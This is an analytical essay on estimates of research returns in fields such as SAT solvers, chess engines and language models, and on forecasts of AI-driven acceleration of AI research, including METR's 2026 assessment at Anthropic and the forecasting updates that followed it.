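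### Estimates from five kinds of software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five areas of software:

| Area | Efficiency gain they used | Estimate of r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfiability (SAT) solvers | Doubling every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubling every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
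| Linear programming | Doubling every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Stockfish (chess) | 55% a year | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Fast progress doesn't guarantee a high r. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving, but the figures imply that the number of people publishing on it grew by nearly 90% a year, compared with about 9% for SAT.

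Only the Stockfish estimate comes from a detailed record. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the engine's strength, and they measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. The quick method gives 55% / 23%, or 2.4, about three times their fitted value. The quick method works best when effort and efficiency grow steadily together, and they did not in this case.

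For each of the other four areas, the researchers had a single figure for total progress. One figure can't determine the formula's three unknown numbers, so they had to combine it with assumptions about which values are plausible. Before they added any data, those assumptions allowed r to be anywhere between 0.03 and 37. The researchers describe the results as tentative and sensitive to the assumptions.

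The figures for total progress are weak too. Erdil and colleagues inferred a doubling every two years for SAT solvers from Moore's law and a sentence in Fichte and colleagues' summary, which credits algorithms with at least as much impact as hardware. Nobody had measured that rate, and Fichte's team had found a near-tie between algorithms and hardware on one set of instances. Grace's summary figure for SAT was about 10% less time each year. With that figure and the same growth in the number of researchers, the quick method gives 1.3 instead of 4.2.

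The quick estimate for linear programming uses the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues found over 20 years. Bixby found an average speedup of 3,300-fold from 1988 to 2004. If the number of researchers grew equally fast in both periods, using his figure instead would raise the estimate from 1.5 to about 7.

The Stockfish result depends on how many Elo points a doubling in speed is worth. At the fastest settings that Hippke tested, a doubling was worth only about a quarter as many points as Erdil and colleagues assume. At that rate, the same Elo gain equals about four times as many doublings, and r rises from 0.8 to about 3.4. So the one estimate with good data could fall on either side of the threshold.

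More data doesn't always help to estimate λ and β separately. Records for the American economy cover 67 years, but productivity and research effort rose so closely together that the records are only about as informative as three independent years would be. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

### Can chess engines or SAT solvers stand for AI research?

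Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such rates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that AI progress could accelerate on a fixed amount of hardware once AI systems do all the research. They gave most weight to language models, whose training efficiency had doubled about every eight months by one estimate. The cost of running them had halved about every four months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

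They also used the survey of textbook algorithms as a guide to what might happen if AI moved to a completely different kind of method. A forecaster who expects current methods to continue can ignore the many algorithms that hardly improved, but those algorithms suggest a substantial chance of very slow progress for an unknown future method.

The language-model rate is disputed. Whitfill's correction, taken at face value, would reduce it to roughly 12% a year. If laboratories increased their staff two- to threefold a year over the same period, r would be between 0.1 and 0.2. This is an extreme case, but it comes from a published objection to the figure the argument relies on most.

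A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the speed of such an acceleration in more detail. Both papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and co-workers published in 2024, so they don't provide independent evidence about r. Ho, who helped produce such estimates, reviewed them with Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They found suggestive evidence for values of r above 1, but thought the data were weak and the models misspecified.

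Small groups of programmers improve chess engines and SAT solvers, as they do AI models, largely by trial and error, and can measure the result. But testing a change to a chess engine takes many quick games on ordinary computers, whereas testing a new way to train a language model may take a large number of expensive chips. By one estimate, OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI researchers have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments, doubling the number of researchers may not double the research they produce.

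A better SAT solver also doesn't do research on SAT solvers. Data on human effort and progress in that field can suggest how quickly ideas get harder to find, but the claim that AI systems would replace the human researchers needs separate evidence. Efficiency is only part of what improves in AI. Eth and Davidson point out that most of AI's recent economic importance came from doing new things, not from doing old things with less computing.

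These comparisons can only include domains where someone has recorded both the progress and the effort behind it. Erdil and colleagues mention economists who wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't tell which research to count, since generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Estimates of r therefore come from an even narrower selection of problems than estimates of progress alone.

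### When better algorithms need more compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate algorithmic efficiency from what a model can do. Better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model contributes more to research. With no growth in staff or chips, progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

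- the return to research, r
- the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point of capability
- the number of points of capability gained for each proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in the same way as the *Rosetta Stone* study. In their calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, so r is 1. The last number is 6.5, which means a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

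Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI progress had become self-sustaining by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Even if that is true and the earlier model gave no benefit, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress had not yet become self-sustaining, though the gain per point seemed to be rising.

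This conclusion depends on the threefold rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of tenfold would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the calculated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how much that should raise estimates of research effort. The inputs are too uncertain for the gap between 9% and 15% to settle the question.

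Their appendix raises a deeper problem. Forecasts like these usually assume that capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute:

C = A × T

If this is right, a tenfold better algorithm is always as good as ten times more compute. But if the main improvements are scale-dependent, a better algorithm may do little without enough compute to make use of it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, in which min(A, T) stands for whichever of the two is smaller:

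C = min(A, T) × T

With invented numbers, the two formulas give:

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |

From the second row to the third, algorithms become ten times better, but capability doesn't change under the alternative formula. AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would reach this limit no matter how clever they were. If someone then builds ten times as many chips, as in the last row, capability rises 100-fold because the better algorithms already exist.

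Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's experiments show "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. That claim is too strong for an extrapolation from tiny models, but the objection to the formula holds even if scale dependence is modest. In that case, rates from years when compute grew four- or fivefold annually may overestimate what algorithms can achieve when compute stays fixed.

They also reply to their own objection. Developers may have invented algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have large computers. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that work better at the existing scale, as academic groups with small budgets already do. Historical data can't show how well this would work, since the leading companies have never had to try.

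Progress can also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no compute, the total only halves. In one test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more improvements.

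### Watching one company

Researchers can look for AI's effect on research inside an AI company instead of inferring it from other fields. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

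Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, conducting about 15 interviews and examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, the METR staff would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

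METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement. AI tools and human researchers depend on each other, so their contributions may not be separable. The same difficulty arises when dividing a speedup between hardware and algorithms.

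A direct assessment avoids several of the weakest steps in the older forecasts. It does not depend on chess or linear programming resembling AI research. It also does not require an estimate of how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow that research, because any such shortage at Anthropic had already affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

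But we can't tell from a twofold acceleration whether r is above 1. If λ and β are both 1 and a new coding tool doubles research effort once, progress immediately becomes twice as fast, then gradually returns to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. If r is greater than 1 and AI does nearly all the research, the first doubling in speed could instead be the start of a continuing acceleration. The two cases look alike at first, and one year of faster progress is too short to distinguish them, especially if the causes at the start of the year differed from those at the end.

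### From one estimate to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its expectations soon after METR's assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter forecasts than before. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it.

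*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change.

They calculated from it that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, which credits AI with 80% of a doubling. The same calculation would give 1.2 if the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, and 2.4 if it were threefold. So the range that METR considered unsurprising includes both a modest gain in productivity and one much larger than the figure behind the new forecast.

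Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
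| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Their earlier model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's own data about automation, or on employees' impressions of their productivity. If progress at Anthropic was unusual or the employees were too optimistic, several of the dates would be wrong in the same direction. Davidson's model also assumes that software can keep accelerating on fixed hardware, which the estimates of r were meant to test.

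The February date has a different weakness. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7-fold or more by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, so the new forecast comes from a small share of them. This is the right procedure if the model was sound and an unlikely outcome occurred, but if the model was wrong, the remaining futures may also be wrong about later years. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

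A simple extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives an even more dramatic prediction, that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her condition holds if r is greater than 1, but not if the acceleration is a one-off gain.

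According to METR, Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it. Critics of this assessment have to rely on METR's judgement because they can't test the evidence themselves, as they could with the solver studies by rerunning programs on public instances.

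An earlier disclosure shows how much redaction can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both versions could be accurate, but they would give a forecaster quite different impressions.

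Anthropic is also only one company. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case Anthropic's true acceleration was smaller. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case the broader figure is a poor guide to Anthropic. Either way, a forecast for the whole industry needs similar access to at least a few other companies, including some whose progress has not been unusually fast.
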